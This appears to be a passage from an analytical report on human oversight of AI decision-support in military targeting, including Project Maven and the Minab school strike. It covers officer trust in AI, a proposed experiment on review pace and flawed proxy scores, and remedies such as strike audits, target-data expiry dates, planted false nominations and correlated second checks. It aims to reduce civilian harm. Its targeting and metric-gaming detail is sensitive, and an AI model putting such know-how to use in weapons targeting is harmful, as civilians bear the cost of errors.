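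Average trust, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when humans kept some control or international rules applied. These sensible preferences contradict the idea that officers trust AI indiscriminately. The answers were fairly stable, with 87% agreement when the same description appeared twice.

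But the survey told officers how precise each system was. In a real headquarters they would have to judge precision themselves, often from a test score that may not hold in new conditions. An officer who insists on high precision could still trust a system that only appears to have it.

General attitudes also don't predict behaviour very well. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) found that military personnel had doubts about working with AI. They may still use it if they have orders to or no practical alternative. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) calls it a serious problem that officers may endorse tools they distrust.

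The West Point study measured attitudes and behaviour in the same people, so it can test more directly whether one predicts the other. Neither participants' general beliefs about AI nor their background in it significantly predicted whether they followed wrong advice. In the larger nine-country sample, trust in AI was related to switching, but switching includes accepting good advice. Opinions about a particular machine may be more informative. Drone players who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed their answers more often, but they gave the ratings afterwards, and some may have rated it highly because they had just deferred to it.

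### The missing experiment

None of the studies cited here combines long shifts, many nominations, output targets and a flawed proxy. Some witnesses described these conditions in Gaza, and in theory they make one another worse. Existing experiments typically use short sessions, do not reward participants for approving more, and introduce errors in the advice at random. A flawed proxy produces systematic errors, and a reviewer who shares the assumptions behind it may find those errors convincing.

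A factorial experiment, in which researchers test every combination of several conditions, could fill the gap. One version would have trained analysts review fictional case files with known answers under these settings:

| Condition | Easier setting | Harder setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of shift | 2 hours | 8 hours |
| Files per hour | 15 | 60 |
| What supervisors reward | Correct decisions | Number of approvals |
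| What the software's score measures | Confirmed membership of an armed group | Phone contact with members |

These make 16 combinations, and researchers would assign analysts to them at random. A third of the files in every group would be false nominations, because a bad proxy would otherwise raise the number of mistakes simply by supplying more false nominations. The main outcome would be the share of false nominations that analysts approved in the last hour, alongside the share of real ones they rejected. Further groups would review the same files with no score, to separate deference to the score from tiredness.

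The test of the theory is whether pace and score interact. Suppose switching to the flawed score raises approvals of false nominations by five percentage points at the slow pace. If it raises them by 15 points at the fast pace, the faster pace has added ten points to the flawed score's effect. If it raises them by only two points, hurried analysts were probably already missing so many mistakes that the flawed score could do little more harm.

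Detecting interactions takes many participants, which may be one reason nobody seems eager to run such a study. If analysts approve 40% of false nominations on average, and decisions by the same analyst are modestly correlated (0.1), an 80% chance of detecting that ten-point interaction would require about 640 analysts, half of them working eight-hour shifts. Detecting an equally large interaction among three conditions would take about four times as many. It would make sense to start with pace and the flawed score, the two conditions a headquarters changes when it loosens a threshold to get a longer list.

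## Proposed corrections and the evidence for them

No published study seems to have tested a remedy in a working targeting headquarters, so the evidence for most proposals comes from places like airports and patent offices, or from online experiments. The proposals would change how forces measure results, how people review target nominations, or what law and Pentagon policy require.

### Checking strikes afterwards

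Larry Lewis, the former adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a person or a machine decides matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". In Lewis's experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of error.

A case from 2019 shows how an error can go uncorrected. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to Shabibi, the vehicle carried three farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died and the third lost an arm. The military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. A detection test would have scored Maven's output as correct because the object was a vehicle.

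A force that investigates only complaints will miss strikes that left nobody able to complain. A random sample of strikes avoids this problem, but it has to be fairly large. If investigators examined 300 of the 13,000 targets struck in Iran and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, or 130 wrong strikes.

The Pentagon has cut its capacity for such work. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The centre went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike.

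Counts of civilian deaths can mislead too, because the force decides who counts as a civilian. A count of zero may only mean that the force classed all the dead as combatants. Turse's *Total Whitewash* (2026) reports that the Pentagon claimed its strikes on boats killed no civilians, and that some government officials called the Pentagon's report a "joke". The Pentagon does sometimes record serious harm. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that the Pentagon accepted that toll for two attacks in Yemen.

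It also matters whether a metric counts total deaths or deaths per strike. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises figures from Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). In the two years before Maven reached Somalia, Airwars documented 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths. In the next two years, it documented 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 deaths. Deaths roughly tripled, but deaths per strike rose by only about a third. A command judged on deaths per strike could improve its score by adding strikes on empty buildings. The figures can't isolate Maven's effect, because President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities shortly before Maven arrived.

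The effect of feedback on reviewers' judgement is also uncertain. Payment and immediate feedback helped people in the Wharton puzzle experiments catch a chatbot's mistakes, but feedback from strike investigations would take months. Research on visual search also suggests that feedback can backfire when errors are rare. People who keep learning that there was nothing to find may search less carefully.

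### Protected sites, expiry dates and suppliers

Scoring errors on schools, hospitals and other protected sites separately would stop a good average from hiding them. The easiest way to game such a score is to test only sites already on the no-strike list. Errors on unlisted schools would then go uncounted, although those schools are probably in more danger than listed ones. Testers could instead choose sites from records that targeting staff do not maintain, such as school registers. They would also have to count false alarms, because software that labelled every building a school would otherwise score perfectly on schools.

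An expiry date on a target's entry would block a strike until someone had compared the entry with recent information. The Decoder reports that American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s were sometimes 10 or 20 years old. Analysts keep data on some kinds of target more current than others. According to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, Iran's navy was historically not a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which may help explain why nobody corrected the Minab entry.

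The labour cost looks modest. If rechecking an entry takes half an hour, rechecking 10,000 entries once a year would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time analysts. Finding qualified people may be harder. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who used to lead Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs.

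Central Command already had warnings about old data, and commanders reportedly bypassed them, so an expiry date that only produced another warning might change little. Reviewers could also reset the date by opening a file and marking it valid. Reviewers revalidated the Minab site without noticing the school. The expiry date could instead be counted from the newest image or report that the reviewer compared with the entry, and the reviewer could be required to record what the building is now. The time limit would need to vary by target, because a mobile launcher's recorded position is out of date within hours, while a runway stays in place for decades.

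Lewis also urges militaries to ask suppliers for functions that prevent civilian harm. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes Palantir's new focus on civilian protection, which suggests that suppliers respond to pressure. But a supplier could satisfy a vague contract with a map layer that shows known schools. Officers might then assume that a blank area has no schools when nobody has checked it. A stricter contract would set the share of schools that the software must find in a hidden test and require it to mark unchecked areas.

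### Limiting the number of nominations

A headquarters could cap nominations at the number its reviewers can check properly. In the invented example, allowing ten minutes per name would mean using the strict list. Compared with the loose list, the strict list would miss 100 more real targets and, if reviewers judged independently, prevent about 1,295 false approvals. The closest real evidence comes from the research on hurried patent examiners.

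Units could get around a cap on nominations by submitting five buildings as one. This would be dangerous at a site like Minab, where one building had become a school. A cap on review hours, with a separate check for each building, would be harder to evade.

Caps do not suit missile defence, where the enemy sets the pace. In a planned campaign, a headquarters could reserve some reviewers for mobile targets and cap the rest.

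### Testing reviewers with false nominations

Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. A headquarters could similarly add nominations it knows to be false to the review queue and record how many its reviewers catch.

Such a test could reveal a decline that the rejection rate hides. In the invented example, loosening the threshold raised the rejection rate even though reviewers caught a smaller share of the false names. Planted files would show this. They would also allow an estimate of how many real errors got through:

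false approvals ≈ *R* × (1 − *c*)/*c*,

where *R* is the number of genuine nominations that reviewers correctly rejected and *c* is the share of planted files they caught. On the strict list, 620 rejections and a catch rate of 63% imply about 360 false approvals. With 100 planted files, the margin of error on the catch rate would be about nine percentage points either way.

The estimate is accurate only if the planted files are as hard to catch as real mistakes. If they were so crude that reviewers caught 90%, the formula would give only 69 false approvals when there were actually 360. Supervisors who want a good score therefore have a reason to plant easy files, and reviewers may learn to recognise planted files. An outside team could write the files and base them on past errors.

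Reviewers can't detect some errors from the file alone. To test for a mistake like the one at Minab, the team would have to put a note contradicting the file in a separate database and see whether anyone checked it. Staff would also need a reliable way to remove every planted file after review, because a fictional target nomination with real coordinates could get someone killed.

Planted files might also keep reviewers alert by making false nominations less rare. The evidence for this comes from research on visual search, and no study cited here tests it on strike reviewers.

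### Judging first and seeing alternatives

Reviewers could record their own judgement before seeing the software's, a practice that earlier research linked to less over-reliance on it. The practice did not protect participants in the drone experiment, who had no evidence to go back to. It is likely to work better if reviewers can open the original imagery and reports.

In targeting, reviewers can infer the software's answer from the fact that a building was nominated. A headquarters could hide the answer by mixing nominated buildings with ordinary ones and asking reviewers what each building is. Using equal numbers of each would double the work, so this may be practical only for a sample of targets or for old entries. Reviewers could also undermine the check by giving answers too vague to be wrong, such as "possible military use".

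Talbert's proposal to show competing hypotheses addresses the problem of the software leaving out options. The best available evidence again comes from a different setting, the number-rule experiment, in which random evidence helped people more than deliberate contradiction did. Reviewers might therefore benefit from seeing a random selection of the underlying reports alongside the software's alternatives.

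Suppliers could meet a requirement to show alternative explanations by adding implausible ones. Testers could check for this by running the system on old cases with known answers and counting how often the true explanation is among those shown.

### Stricter rules on proportionality

The current proportionality rule gives commanders broad discretion and, as Shereshevsky points out, applies equally to all legitimate targets. Shereshevsky and Shany propose presuming AI-assisted strikes unlawful above a fixed level of civilian harm, which would narrow that discretion.

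A fixed number would be easier to enforce than a standard of "excessive" harm. But if commanders applied it before a strike, they would have to rely on an estimate of how many people are present, which could be as far off as the Israeli occupancy model's.

Staff might also wrongly treat the limit as the whole test. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* argues that attackers must fully meet their duties of constant care and precaution before and during the proportionality assessment. On that view, under a limit of five civilian deaths, a strike expected to kill three could still be unlawful if waiting an hour would have spared them.

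If the rule covered only AI-assisted strikes, a force could have an analyst "find" a target again by hand and call the strike unassisted. The rule would also encourage forces to use the worse method if the software is better than analysts at identifying civilians. Applying the same limit to all strikes would avoid both problems, but it would be a much larger change to the law, and states would probably resist it.

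Keeping the limit secret would make it harder for an enemy to place just enough civilians near its forces to prevent an attack, but outsiders then couldn't tell whether an attacker had respected the limit.

### Weapons policy, testing and pauses

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires realistic testing and, for some weapons, senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding. Extending it to decision-support systems would mainly add these checks, because a person already makes the final decision.

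The extended policy would need a narrow scope, because a senior review of every function in Maven would be slow and pointless. It could cover only the functions that nominate or rank targets, or that estimate how many civilians are present. It would also have to allow for quick updates. In Ukraine, Maven's contractors sometimes retrained models overnight, and a full review each time would have kept worse models in use. Officials could instead approve a standard test in advance and release any update that passes it.

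The Air Force's overconfident target-recognition program is good evidence for testing under changed conditions, since its weakness appeared in a test rather than in combat. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, argues that forces using AI in targeting must ensure its accuracy and reliability as part of their duty to verify targets, which would make testing a legal obligation. But testing the software alone would probably have missed the Minab error, which went uncorrected because one database was not linked to another. To catch such errors, testers would have to run the whole process, from database to approval, on files that include old and false entries.

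Under Hegseth's strategy, by contrast, a monthly board can waive any requirement that is not in statute, so a testing requirement would be safe from waiver only if Congress wrote it into law.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) criticises the lack of a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Pausing every strike could endanger troops, and an enemy might stage or exaggerate an incident to trigger the rule. A narrower pause would have suited the Minab case, because Central Command could have suspended strikes on targets with old, unchecked entries and continued the others.

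Critics of the Pentagon's earlier civilian-harm programme said extra review steps hampered effectiveness in battle, according to Newswav. This objection applies more to caps and slower review, which take time during a war, than to expiry checks and software tests, which can take place beforehand.

The need for secrecy is a stronger reason not to publish test results than not to collect them. The Pentagon's Inspector General could examine test data in secret and publish only whether a unit had met its standard. The 2022 audit of Maven's contracts shows that inspectors can get access.

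### Central Command's changes after Minab

Central Command has adopted a few of these ideas. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, citing Bloomberg, says the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the Minab strike. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is military or civilian. The command also added more open-source intelligence and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets. Officials say Maven does not select or remove targets by itself.

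These changes address the reported causes fairly directly, since public maps and listings showed the school. But there are no public figures for how many false entries the new checks find. Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst resolves a flag in Maven and nobody edits the database, the next user may find the same false entry, which is close to what happened after the analyst's note in 2019. According to Human Rights Watch, earlier American safeguards included teams that advised on the civilian environment, and software can only partly replace them.

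Automated screening could still save a lot of work. Suppose that 10 of 5,000 entries are actually civilian sites, and that the software flags 90% of those and 5% of the sound entries. It would raise about 260 flags. Checking them at half an hour each would take 130 hours, compared with 2,500 for the whole list. However, only nine of the flags would be correct, and a commander in a hurry might start to ignore them. Requiring someone to clear each flag before a strike would reduce that risk.

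Testers could evaluate the new checks by running them on several hundred old entries whose current use is known. Success on the Minab entry alone would be weak evidence that they work, because the developers knew about that entry when they made the changes.

### When a second automated check helps

A second check helps to the extent that it catches errors the first one missed. If the two checks miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of all false entries, the share that both miss is

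*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)],

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. Suppose each check misses 20 of 100 false entries. If their misses are unrelated, four entries get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 12 do. If they always miss the same entries, all 20 get through and the second check has added nothing except false reassurance.

How strongly the checks' errors are correlated depends mostly on where the checks get their information. Buying a second model from a different company doesn't help much if both models read the same false record.

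| Second check | What it may share with the first | Likely result at Minab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another model rereads the target file | The false record | Repeats the military label |
| An image model examines a new photograph | Training labels copied from the target database | Finds the school, unless it learned the false label |
| Software searches public maps and business listings | Very little | Finds the school |
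| Software searches other intelligence databases | Reports that copied the original entry | Finds the 2019 note, if the databases are connected |

Several reports that agree may come from one source. If three databases copied their label from the same old survey, software that counts them as three confirmations will greatly overestimate the probability that the label is correct. To prevent this, the databases would have to record where each claim came from and when someone last observed the site.

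Targeting experts quoted by The Decoder suggest automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps and sending any conflicts to a person. Human review matters because an enemy could mark a launcher site as a school. A missing label is also weak evidence that a building is not a school or clinic, since many maps are incomplete, especially where recently displaced people have set up schools or clinics in other buildings.

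The Pentagon's AI assistant for assessing civilian harm could repeat targeting mistakes if it relied on the file that justified the strike. If the file misidentified a school as a factory, the assistant might do the same and record the attack as a success. Hospital records, local death notices and photographs taken after the strike could help it find the error.
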